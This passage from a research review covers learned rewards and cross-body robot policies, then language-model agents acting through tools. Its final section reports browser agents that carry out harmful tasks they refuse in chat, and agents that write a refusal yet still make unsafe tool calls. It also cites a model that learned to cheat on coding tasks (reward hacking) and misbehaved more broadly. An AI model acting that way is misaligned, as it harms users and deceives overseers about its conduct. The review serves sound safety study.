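3. Go back from this counterpart to the first video, using the same kind of weights as probabilities of landing on each frame.
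4. Adjust the encoder so that the expected landing point is the frame where the cycle began.

If the cycle starts at frame t and the expected landing point is μ, the error is (μ − t)². Suppose t = 4 and the probabilities of landing on frames 3, 4 and 5 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Then μ = 4.5 and the error is 0.25.

A stick-shaped body keeps its shape throughout a video, so its shape can't be used to tell frame 4 from frame 5. The number of blocks in the target zone does change, whichever body is in the video. Training therefore favours features that mark the stage of the task over features that identify the body.

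The reward compares the current image with the way successful runs end:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, and g is the average embedding of the final frames of all the demonstrations. The constant κ sets the scale, and Zakka and colleagues set it to the average distance between the embeddings of the first frames and g.

A small example uses embeddings of two numbers instead of 32. Three demonstrations end at (4, 1), (5, −1) and (6, 0), so g = (5, 0). If they all start at (0, 0), κ = 5. The reward is then −25/5 = −5 for the starting image, −0.8 for an image at (3, 0), and 0 for an image at (5, 0). The robot receives this reward at every step, so it gets the highest total by quickly making the scene look finished and keeping it that way.

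### Sweeping with sticks and a gripper

The main test is a two-dimensional sweeping task in which the learner has to push three blocks of debris into a zone at the top of the screen. Three of the four bodies are sticks of different lengths, which can turn and move forwards or backwards. The fourth is a round gripper that can also close its two arms. The long stick can sweep all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. On average, the gripper's demonstrations took 2.3 times as long as the long stick's.

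Zakka and colleagues collected 1,000 successful demonstrations from each body. They left out one body at a time, trained the encoder on the other three, and used the resulting reward to train the missing body. They repeated this with three other ways of learning a reward:

- a classifier that recognises final frames
- TCN, which in this version learns which frames of a video are close together in time
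- LIFS, which matches frames from different bodies by assuming that they all work at the same pace

In learning curves averaged over five training runs, the new bodies did significantly better with XIRL's reward than with the others. They also learned at least as fast with it as with the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. The true reward stays at zero until the first block reaches the zone, whereas XIRL's reward also rises with progress towards that point.

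The team then used videos of real people pushing an object to train a simulated Sawyer arm to push a puck. The arm needed less practice than with the simulator's success signal alone, and less than with RLV, an earlier method for which people had to pair frames of human and robot videos by hand. The comparison with RLV is rough because the RLV results came from an earlier paper that used a different implementation of the learning algorithm. Zakka and colleagues did not train a physical robot.

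They tested the reward on real videos of people moving five pens into one cup and then into another. The 93 videos show nine "bodies", including bare hands, tweezers, kitchen tongs and a lobster costume, whose average times ranged from 10.8 to 38.1 seconds. A run that ended with the pens still in the first cup received about half the reward of a finished one. This suggests that the encoder can track progress across very different movements, but the bodies in the published examples had appeared in its training videos.

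### A reward for looking finished

Every demonstration in XIRL's sweeping data succeeded. The final frames therefore share whatever is usually true at the end of a successful run, including the blocks being in the zone and probably the stick being near it. The encoder has no example in which only one of these is true.

Rewarding partial progress has a similar weakness. In one run that Zakka and colleagues plotted, an arm hit a drawer instead of opening it, and XIRL still gave some reward for moving towards the drawer. They consider this useful guidance, and it probably is early in training. But if the drawer is hard for a robot to open, the robot could learn just to stay in front of it.

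Mattson and colleagues tested what happens when some demonstrations fail. They used the same sweeping task, with 200 demonstrations from each body, divided evenly by how many blocks reached the zone. They trained the reward on three bodies and tested it on the medium stick. With XIRL's reward, the stick could not get even one block close to the zone, although they had computed g only from successful final states. In one failed run they plotted, the reward still rose sharply at the end. They attribute this to cycle-consistency, which matches the last frames of all the videos, so the encoder learns to treat any ending as a success.

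Two methods used simulated human feedback to learn from the mixed data. One sorted the demonstrations into groups of similar quality and matched frames only within a group. The other learned the reward from 5,000 judgements of which of two runs went better. Both worked much better than XIRL did on the mixed data, but not as well as XIRL trained only on successes. The team generated the feedback from the true scores, and real people might give noisier answers.

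The second fix produced a new proxy. The learned reward rose as blocks entered the zone, but only slightly after the second block. The policies learned to push as many blocks as possible in a single sweep, after which going back for the rest would have added little reward.

How accurately a reward ranked recorded runs did not predict how well it would train a policy. XIRL's reward learned from mixed data ordered 75% of pairs of runs correctly, but the reward learned from grouped demonstrations, which ordered 71% correctly, trained a far better policy. A reward can rank most recordings correctly and still be wrong in the few situations that matter during training.

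### Scoring objects instead of whole images

XIRL's reward also depends on how the scene looks. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, therefore replaced the image with a graph of objects. GraphIRL uses an object detector to draw a box around each object, and records the boxes' corners and the distances between their centres. It then applies cycle-consistency and the same kind of reward as XIRL to these numbers, which contain no colours or textures.

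In the sweeping task, GraphIRL and XIRL each learned a reward from three bodies and used it to train the fourth in scenes that looked different. GraphIRL's reward led to 58% success for the gripper and 99% for the long stick, compared with 35% and 56% for XIRL's.

They also learned rewards from videos of people, trained policies in simulation using only those rewards, and ran the policies on a real robot arm 15 times per task.

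| Task on the real arm | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push a cube to a target | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 60% | 53% |

XIRL's reward was low even in successful runs because the simulated scene looked so different from the human videos. In a failed push, XIRL's reward rose although the cube was not moving towards the target. GraphIRL's reward stayed flat in that case, so it tracked the goal more closely.

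Bounding boxes record only an object's position and size, so a reward based on them couldn't reflect whether a stain is gone. It could represent the egg-sorting rule only if the detector distinguished white eggs from brown ones.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) also bases its reward on objects, but scores each step instead of the distance to a final state. A model learns from first-person videos of people to predict how points in the scene will move next. The robot earns reward when the objects it handles move as predicted. Starting from ten demonstrations on the robot, the method trained policies entirely on the physical robot, and they matched or outperformed those from earlier methods. Because the reward still measures motion, the robot could earn it by moving a rag along the predicted path without removing the stain.

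### Rewards from vision-language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used models pretrained on images and text to score robot videos against a written instruction. Such a model can in principle score videos of any robot. One, Robometer, was trained on more than a million recordings, including failed attempts, of 21 kinds of robot.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators of this kind on 1,117 videos of five robots. Given several finished attempts at a task, the best evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time.

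They were much worse at detecting setbacks, such as a dropped object. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the best balance between missed setbacks and false alarms, detected only 24% of the setbacks when it received the frames in order. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf, and two of the nine evaluators shown in the plot gave a higher score afterwards. Placing an object in the wrong spot was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

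The usual test for these models cannot reveal the problem because it measures whether scores rise with time in videos of successful attempts. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time. It got a perfect 1.0, while the best real evaluator got 0.93. In videos where progress was reversed or the task remained unfinished, the scores from nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

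*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared the judgements of three reward models with those of people who had watched the same robots. For simple picking and placing, the models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better in 72 to 77% of cases. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52 and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, nuts spilled outside a plate while two of the models kept raising their scores. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of failures in the training data and report that showing one model videos of real failures improved its judgements.

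### Opening the wrong drawer

A flawed score does more harm when a robot trains on it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. They compared it with policies trained on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The table gives the share of attempts that opened the requested drawer and the share that opened the upper one instead.

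| Policy | Simulation: requested | Simulation: wrong | Real robot: requested | Real robot: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, corrected | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score raised the policy's success rate on the task but also made it much more likely to open the wrong drawer, a problem that a team tracking only the success rate would have missed.

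Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts together, because most other failures accomplished little. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original policy π₀ has a known optimum, in which an attempt τ with score r(τ) has probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. To simplify, we can give every attempt the average score of its kind, which is about 0.18 for the other failures. With β = 0.5, the formula then raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, close to the measured results. The share of the other failures, which score low, falls.

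When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant, much as π0.5's actions often didn't depend on which object was requested.

For the corrected reward in the last row, software returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position in the simulator, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned 0.19 on average, less than the 0.27 average across all attempts. This correction works only when training takes place in simulation.

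This experiment shows how a policy exploits a learned reward, but the robot's body did not change, so it doesn't show how often a new body makes the exploitation worse. The exploitation also isn't goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal. Learning a reward adds another stage at which a proxy can replace the intended goal.

### Which errors reach the new body

A policy that copies actions also learns movements and visual cues that suited the old body. *UniLatent* (2026) trained policies on a simulated Franka arm, where they succeeded in 80 to 97% of trials. Success fell to between 0 and 5% on two other arms with the same number of joints and the same end-effector commands. The arms differed in appearance and geometry. Training an encoder to produce similar representations for pictures of different arms in the same pose raised the average success rate to 76%. As He and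 Xu note, a policy's mistakes change what it observes next, so small errors compound.

A learned reward doesn't carry over the old movements, because the new body finds its own through practice. It can still carry over a dependence on appearance, as XIRL's low scores for successful runs showed. Its typical error is a mistaken standard of success. A copied policy that doesn't suit the new arm usually fails noticeably, whereas a policy trained on a mistaken reward becomes skilled at meeting the wrong standard, and further training can make this worse. In the drawer experiment, wrong openings increased as training moved the policy further from its starting point.

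One practical advantage of a learned reward is that researchers can test what it measures before any robot trains on it. For the sweeping task, they could give XIRL's reward one picture with all the blocks in the zone and the stick far away, and another with the stick in the zone and the blocks far away. If the second picture scored higher, the reward would be measuring where the stick is. Repeating the test with a body absent from the demonstrations would show whether the reward still measures the same thing.

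Luo and colleagues use a check of this kind. They run the untrained policy 120 to 512 times, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. In all nine of their studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and it takes far fewer attempts than a training run, which uses 5,040. However, somebody has to decide in advance which wrong outcomes to label.

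## Combining many robot bodies in one policy

Even with a learned reward, each new robot still has to learn its own movements through practice. Some roboticists try to avoid that practice by training one policy on many bodies and giving it a description of the body it controls. If the policy learns how movements should vary with the description, it may be able to control a robot it was never trained on.

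### Measurements and graphs

The simplest description is a fixed list of measurements. For the two-joint arm this could be the lengths of the two links. To bring the hand to a point at distance d from the shoulder, the elbow angle has to satisfy

cos θ₂ = (d² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁ L₂)

A policy that receives both the link lengths and the cup's position can learn to approximate this formula from enough examples. With the cup at (1, 1) and a second link of length 0.8, it could find the angle of about 77 degrees even if it had never trained with a second link of that length. Without the link lengths, the policy would get the same input for every arm, so it couldn't choose the right angle for each one.

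A fixed list has no room for a third link, so bodies with different numbers of joints need a more flexible description. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *NerveNet*, used a graph in which each node stands for a body part and each connection for a physical attachment. The policy works in three steps:

1. One small network, the same for every part, turns that part's sensor readings into a list of numbers.
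2. The policy passes a message from each part to its neighbours and updates each part's numbers with the messages it receives. It can repeat this step so that information travels further.
3. A shared output network turns each part's numbers into a command for its joint.

Adding a leg adds nodes to the graph but requires no new networks. Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that differed in size or had a disability. They report that its policies transferred significantly better than those of other models, in some cases without training on the new body.

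Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020), in *One Policy to Control Them All*, went further and built the whole policy from copies of a single module, one for each limb. Each module receives only its own limb's sensor readings and messages of 32 numbers from neighbouring limbs. The messages travel from the ends of the limbs to the torso and then back out, and the modules output their commands during this second pass.

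Huang and colleagues trained these policies by reinforcement learning on two-dimensional simulated bodies, including 12 walkers, 8 humanoids and 15 "cheetahs", and held back 20% of the variants for testing. One policy could control several kinds of body, including variants it had not trained on. Policies that passed messages in only one direction did worse. The researchers explain that these bodies have no gait in common. A two-legged walker can alternate its legs, a one-legged body has to hop, and a walker with one short leg has to lead with one leg and drag the other.

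The shared policy therefore can't be repeating one fixed movement on every body. However, every body had the same task, moving forwards, so the experiment could not show whether the policy pursues a goal or has learned a suitable gait for each kind of body.

### Whether the graph helps

Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020), in *My Body is a Cage*, tested whether the policies benefited from knowing how the limbs connect. They replaced the body's graph with either a star, in which every limb connects directly to a central one, or a line, in which the limbs form a chain whatever the body looks like. If the true connections matter, both changes should lower performance.

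For Huang's method, the star worked as well as the true graph, and only the line did worse. For NerveNet, all the graphs worked about equally well, and the star was marginally best. Kurin and colleagues suggest that a body's graph makes communication harder because information from a foot must pass through several limbs to reach an arm, and some may be lost at each step.

They then dropped the graph and used a *transformer*, a network that processes a set of items, called tokens, and lets each one use information from all the others. With one token per limb, a foot and an arm can exchange information directly. This policy substantially outperformed Huang's method, although each experiment used only three training runs.

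Each token still contained the limb's type, its position relative to the torso and the range of its joint, which were enough for the policy to tell left from right. The experiments show that the list of connections added little to this information. They do not show that a policy can do without information about its body.

In *MetaMorph*, Gupta, Fan and colleagues (2022) included more information about the body in each token, combining a limb's sensor readings with physical measurements, including its length, radius and density and the axes and limits of its joints. They trained one policy on 100 simulated robots with very different shapes. In all three test environments, it outperformed a graph network that received the same information, and it matched the average reward of 100 networks trained separately, one for each robot.

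A policy trained on many bodies at once can also fail to learn some of them well, however the bodies are described to it. A robot that falls over easily has short practice runs, so it supplies less data, learns more slowly and keeps falling. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave robots with short runs more practice. Without this, the policy failed to learn good control for 10 to 15% of the robots, a failure that an average over all bodies can easily hide.

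More recent evidence suggests that the graph matters somewhat more. In *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of the robot's body to π0.5, the vision-language-action model from earlier sections, and tested it on three simulated tasks with a Franka arm.

| Added to π0.5 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.7% |
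| One token per joint | 36.0% |
| Tokens and the graph of joints | 36.9% |
| Tokens and joint measurements | 37.7% |
| Tokens, graph and measurements | 47.4% |

Adding the graph to the tokens alone made almost no difference, but adding it once the policy also had the measurements raised average success by about ten points. In every second layer of the network, each joint could exchange information only with its neighbours in the graph. Applying this limit in every layer lowered average success to 30.1%, which fits Kurin's explanation that a body's graph can obstruct communication. Although the version with all three additions did better than the original model on average, it put a cube in a bowl in only 5.7% of trials, compared with 18.3% for the original. The comparison used the same kind of arm for training and testing, so it shows that a policy can use a description of its body, but not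 that the description helps with a new body.

### A thousand teachers and one student

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a policy on more bodies helps it control new ones. They generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in thigh and calf length, foot size, the number of knees per leg (from none to three) and how far the knees could bend. The team held back 204 of the robots for testing.

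They used distillation, with a separate teacher for each body:

1. Reinforcement learning trained one specialist policy per robot to walk at a commanded speed and direction. Training all the specialists took more than two trillion simulated steps, or about five days on 160 graphics processors.
2. Each specialist for a training robot then walked for 12 seconds in 4,096 parallel simulations. This produced about two billion examples of what the specialists did in particular states.
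3. A single student, a network with 2.1 million parameters, learned to reproduce those actions.

Ai and colleagues chose this method because it kept memory use manageable and training stable with so many bodies. The student's training minimises the average of

‖π(s, φ(e)) − a‖²

over all the examples. Here a is the specialist's action in state s, and φ(e) is the description of body e. The description contains 18 numbers for each joint, such as its position, its axis, its limits and the greatest torque its motor can produce. The student applies the same networks to every joint and outputs one command per joint, so it can control a robot with any number of them.

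The team trained students on different shares of the training robots and tested them all on the same unseen robots. As the share rose from 5% (about 40 robots) to 100% (808), the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30. For students trained and tested on one type of robot, more training bodies could double the reward. The gains for four-legged and six-legged robots levelled off at around 100 training bodies, but humanoids continued to improve, probably because they are harder to balance.

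More data from the same few robots did not have this effect. When the student trained on only 5% of the bodies, its performance had nearly peaked by the time it had four times as much data from each. This is good evidence that a small set of bodies isn't enough. However, the main comparison increased the number of bodies and the total amount of data together, as in the dispute over pooled robot data.

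The student that trained on all three types of robot earned two to five times as much reward on the mixed test as students that trained on one type. This is weak evidence about whether training on six-legged robots helps with controlling a humanoid, because each of the other students was tested mostly on types it had never controlled. A fairer test would compare the mixed student with the humanoid student on humanoids alone. In a map of the mixed student's internal activity, the three types form separate groups, which contain smaller groups based on the number of knees. Ai and colleagues conclude that what the student learned generalises mostly within a type.

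### Tests on real robots and stiff knees

The team ran the best student on two real robots without further training, giving it only the manufacturer's description of each body. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked on a flat laboratory floor, but less well than the Go2.

These robots were new to the student but not very different from its training bodies. Ai and colleagues had based the generated robots partly on the Go2 and H1, then excluded the closest versions from training. The training humanoid most like the H1 differed from it by a few centimetres in the position of each joint and by about 10 centimetres in height. The real tests therefore show that the student could handle moderate changes of shape and the difference between simulation and reality.

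The researchers also used software to limit how far the Go2's knees could bend, in 12 different configurations. With its right rear knee restricted, the robot held that leg further back and walked with a stable limp. The limp differed from its normal gait, but training had included robots with stiff knees, whose teachers had already learned to walk. The student may therefore have copied one of their solutions and adjusted it to a slightly different body.

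A simulated test went beyond the training range. The table gives the student's average reward with different knee limits. Rewards can't be compared across columns because the robots' bodies affect how large the reward can be.

| Knee range, as a share of normal | Humanoids | Four legs | Six legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, present in training | 19 | 49 | 34 |
| 20%, present in training | 14 | 36 | 21 |
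| 10%, new | 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 0.1%, new | 4 | 26 | 20 |

Rewards were higher with knees limited to 10% than to 20%, which seems odd. The last two rows come from a modified set of robots, so other differences between the bodies may have affected those results. The clearest result is that humanoids lost most of their reward when their knees were almost locked, while six-legged robots kept much of theirs. A humanoid with almost locked knees might need a gait that no teacher had used. The student can't discover such a gait by copying, but it might through further reinforcement learning on the new body.

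### Faults that a student can copy

The student learns to copy each teacher's actions but never receives the teachers' reward. It therefore doesn't learn whether an action was useful, and can copy bad actions as closely as good ones.

The reward itself is only an approximation of good walking. It has 18 terms, of which two reward the robot for matching the commanded velocity and rate of turning. The other 16 are penalties, for example for jerky actions, hard footfalls and joint angles far from a standing pose. Ai and colleagues changed four of the weights for humanoids to improve the style of their gait. The term for walking speed is proportional to

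exp(−|v − c|² / 0.25)

where v is the robot's velocity and c the commanded velocity, in metres per second. If the command is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that walks at 0.4 still receives 96% of this term, and one that stands still receives 37%. A teacher could therefore lose very little by walking slightly too slowly, and might gain more by avoiding penalties. The student would then learn the slow gait as the correct response to the command.

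The real H1 walked sideways slowly, and Ai and colleagues saw the same in simulation. They do not report how fast the teachers walked sideways, so the student may have inherited this fault from them or introduced it itself.

Whether a fault passes to new bodies probably depends on how many teachers have it. Suppose three teachers with similar bodies bend a knee too far, by 8, 3 and 4 degrees. A student that can't reproduce every small difference between them will tend towards the average error of 5 degrees. Averaging cancels the differences between the teachers but leaves the error they share. Training on more bodies should therefore remove individual faults better than shared ones. A mismatch between the reward and what the designers wanted is likely to cause shared faults, because all the teachers learned from essentially the same reward.

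Averaging can also create a fault that no teacher had. If two teachers have almost the same body, but one starts walking with the left leg and the other with the right, the average of their commands may move neither leg far enough.

Distillation has one advantage over training each new robot on a flawed reward, as in the drawer experiment. A student copies its teachers rather than searching for new ways to raise a score, so its faults should mostly be those its teachers had already learned and its own copying errors.

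No one seems to have published measurements of how often faults pass from teachers to new robot bodies in this way. Ai and colleagues scored the student with the teachers' own reward, so a fault that this reward does not penalize would not lower the student's score. He and Xu list incompatible tasks and forgetting as the first failures to test for when researchers reuse a policy, including by distillation, but inherited faults would need a separate test.

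Researchers could test whether a student policy carries its teachers' habits to new bodies by giving some teachers a harmless but noticeable habit, such as lifting the left front foot unusually high. They would vary the share of teachers with the habit and count how many robots not used in training showed it. They could then test the student on a body where the habit causes falls. If it kept lifting the foot, it would have carried over the movement at the expense of walking.

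Even such a test would provide little evidence about goals, because the task, walking at a commanded velocity, is itself defined by movement. It involves no object like the cup, which can be moved without changing the goal. Tasks with objects make it easier to distinguish the movement from its result.

### OmniAct and 800,000 robot arms

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, applied training on many bodies to arms that pick up and place objects, and open and close things. The paper's title refers to a million arms, but the final dataset contains 800,196, with about 1.03 million successful demonstrations. Software generated the arms, often by combining parts from several designs. It rejected those that collided with themselves or could not reach typical grasping positions, leaving fewer than one candidate in 200.

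OmniAct is a 400-million-parameter network that receives camera images, an instruction and a description of the arm. The description has a token for each joint and fingertip, and gives their current 3D positions relative to each camera. Unlike a list of link lengths, these positions show where the arm is in relation to the objects in the picture. The description also gives the axis along or around which each joint moves, and the network receives the number of steps between any two parts in the arm's graph.

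Fan and colleagues tested OmniAct in 2,000 simulated episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new. It succeeded in 63.0% of them, compared with 57.9% for the best alternative and 17.8% for π0.5. A general language model that directed the arms also did worse than OmniAct on the tasks it attempted.

OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time. The best alternative, at 57.9%, was a version of UMI, an earlier method that does not use a description of the robot. The team trained it on the same simulated demonstrations with the same camera views. Removing the description from OmniAct lowered its success rate by the same 5.1 points, so the gap between the two policies mainly measures the benefit of describing the arm. Both had already benefited from the huge variety of arms in training. The description helped most with placing an object, where OmniAct succeeded 59.6% of the time and UMI 48.7%.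 It made almost no difference to opening things (60.9% and 60.6%).

Reducing the number of training arms had a larger effect. Success fell by 6.5 points with half of the arms and by 26.8 points with an eighth. Each arm had only one or two demonstrations, so these cuts also removed a similar share of the data.

The team then tested OmniAct on two real arms it had not been trained on, with 20 starting arrangements for each. MolmoAct2 is a robot policy with separate versions for these two kinds of arm.

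| Test | OmniAct | UMI, same demonstrations | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated new arms | 63.0% | 57.9% | 14.7% |
| Real Franka | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Real OpenYAM | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The Franka is fairly typical of the training arms, but the OpenYAM has a shorter reach than almost 99% of them and had a gripper that none of the policies had trained with. OmniAct's 13 successes in 20 trials are impressive next to MolmoAct2's 7, since MolmoAct2 had trained on this kind of arm. With so few trials, however, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about one time in nine.

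The contrast is much stronger with UMI, which succeeded 11 times with the Franka and never with the OpenYAM. A description of the body therefore seems to matter most when the new body is unusual, and Fan and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A policy can apparently infer a lot about a typical arm from camera images, but the inference becomes unreliable for an arm unlike those in training.

### Different grasps for different arms

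Fan and colleagues also compared how OmniAct moved the OpenYAM and the Lite6, another real arm with a relatively short reach. When an object was close, both arms approached it from above. When it was near the limit of the Lite6's reach, the Lite6 approached from the side, with its gripper only about 20 degrees from the table. The OpenYAM could reach that distance easily and still came from above.

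The approach also depended on the object when the arm stayed the same. The OpenYAM picked up a cube from above but turned its gripper level with the table to take a knife by the side of its blade. When the container was close to the object, OmniAct sometimes used the OpenYAM's long last link to swing the gripper across to the container, instead of lifting the object and dropping it in.

The comparison between the OpenYAM and the Lite6 is the most relevant to transfer because only the arm changed. Reusing the OpenYAM's joint commands would have moved the Lite6's hand to the wrong place, and reusing the path of the hand would have meant approaching from above, which might have failed to reach the object. OmniAct changed both the commands and the path and still grasped the object, which suggests that it carried over something closer to the goal. In the handwriting experiments, by contrast, personal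 style survived, which suggests that writers kept the path as well.

The evidence is limited to a few observed grasps. Fan and colleagues do not report how often each arm used each approach, or whether a grasp from above would have failed with the Lite6.

A more serious reservation is that the training demonstrations were already fitted to each arm. A planner computed movements that each arm could carry out, starting from grasps at randomly rotated angles, and the team kept only the successful attempts. Fan and colleagues call the swinging movement "plausibly a side-effect" of this method.

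The filter alone can produce different strategies for different arms. Suppose the planner tries ten grasps from above and ten from the side for a distant object. A long arm succeeds with eight from above and four from the side, while a short arm succeeds with one from above and four from the side. The filter keeps only the successful grasps, so two thirds of the long arm's demonstrations come from above, compared with one fifth of the short arm's. A policy that copies these proportions will grasp from above more often with the long arm, even if it has no representation of what either approach is for.

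OmniAct still had to apply what it had learned to arms outside its data, and the OpenYAM differed a lot from most of them. It must therefore have learned a general relation between an arm's shape, an object's position and a suitable grasp. That is more than a stored movement for each body, but it could still be a rule such as "approach from the side when the arm is almost fully stretched". The same difficulty arises with the monkeys that learned to use reversed pliers, because they too had practised the new movement before anyone recorded the result.

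*Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided fitted demonstrations. It took only the required relations between hand and objects from a human video, turned them into a reward, and learned the movement through reinforcement learning. A more informative test of OmniAct would remove every side grasp by short arms from the training data but keep those by long arms. If OmniAct still used a side grasp when a short arm could not reach an object from above, copying demonstrations for similar arms could no longer explain the grasp.

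Some of OmniAct's tasks give more direct evidence of whether it follows the intended goal. On new arms in new scenes, it placed objects correctly in 54.5% of episodes when the instruction included a colour, and in 48.7% when the object had to go next to another one. The team had generated scenes and tasks separately for each arm, so the type of arm should not have predicted the task, whereas in Open X-Embodiment it often did. A policy that ignored the instruction would probably do badly on these tasks if the scene offered several plausible objects or containers. But dropped and misplaced objects both count as failures in these results, and only misplaced ones would suggest that OmniAct was pursuing a different goal.

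## Language models that act through browsers and robots

OmniAct and the other policies described so far had to keep a skill when their body changed. A chat model that gains control of a browser or a robot should also keep its standards of conduct. Its developers have usually trained it to decline harmful requests, and they would want it to decline the same requests when it can carry them out.

In chat, the model can only produce text. As an agent, it can also issue *tool calls*, which are structured commands for other software to carry out, such as to click a link, send a payment or move a robot to the fridge. A chat model that writes a refusal when asked to help with fraud has also avoided helping, but a model with tools can write the refusal and still send the payment. Training may therefore have taught the model to avoid the harm, which is the intended goal, or only to write refusals,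 which is a proxy.

### Refusing in chat and refusing with tools

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave 100 harmful tasks to chat models and to browser agents built on the same models. Models that refused harmful instructions in chat often attempted them in the browser. *SafeArena* (2025) measured refusal only in the browser, and the rates varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of plainly worded harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused them.

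Even giving models access to information can make them refuse less often. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), refusal rates fell on all four benchmarks once the models could look things up. Instructions to behave safely only partly reversed the fall.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap request by request in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools, such as one that starts a wire transfer. A program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates they report.

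| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusal in chat can help predict what it will do with tools. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the request in chat, though for Qwen a refusal made little difference. Command R looks safest because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, so its low rate on harmful ones partly reflects how seldom it uses tools.

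Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, narrowed the gap. Among requests the models had refused in chat, unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. Qwen still made them 39% of the time.

The requests were worded differently in the two settings because the versions with tools mentioned particular tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the whole gap to the tools themselves.

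Refusal rates can also confuse inability with unwillingness, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses the difference. A chat model might answer a request to transfer money by saying that it has no access to a bank. If researchers count this as a refusal, the model will seem to behave worse once it gets access, even though its willingness hasn't changed. This confusion probably had little effect on the table, since the same five models declined at most 1% of harmless requests in chat.

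Gupta and colleagues also looked for a refusal signal inside the networks. For each model, they took the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless chat requests, and measured new activity along that direction. In four of the five models the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal to its chat level stopped 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls, but only 13 to 34% of the other models'. Most of the stopped calls were not replaced by safer ones, and 80 to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

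Some models refuse a harmful request in writing but still carry it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. Failure to recognise the harm does not easily explain these calls, because the model had just declined the request. One would expect such calls from a model that had learned to write refusals rather than to avoid harm.

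But the same paper has evidence that refusing in text and refusing to make harmful tool calls are connected. Its fine-tuning data contained 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers, and no tool calls. On 296 different harmful requests, the rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. If written refusals were only a habit of wording, this training should not have changed the calls. The experiment used one training run per model, and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, also became less willing to use the tool for harmless requests. Still, what these models learned in text partly carried over to their tool calls.

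Training in more varied situations seems to help. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists more diverse safety training as one of three remedies that worked. OpenAI also reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas the training did not cover. But a new area is a smaller change than a new set of actions, so this result is only indirect evidence about a change of body.

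### Tests of robot planners

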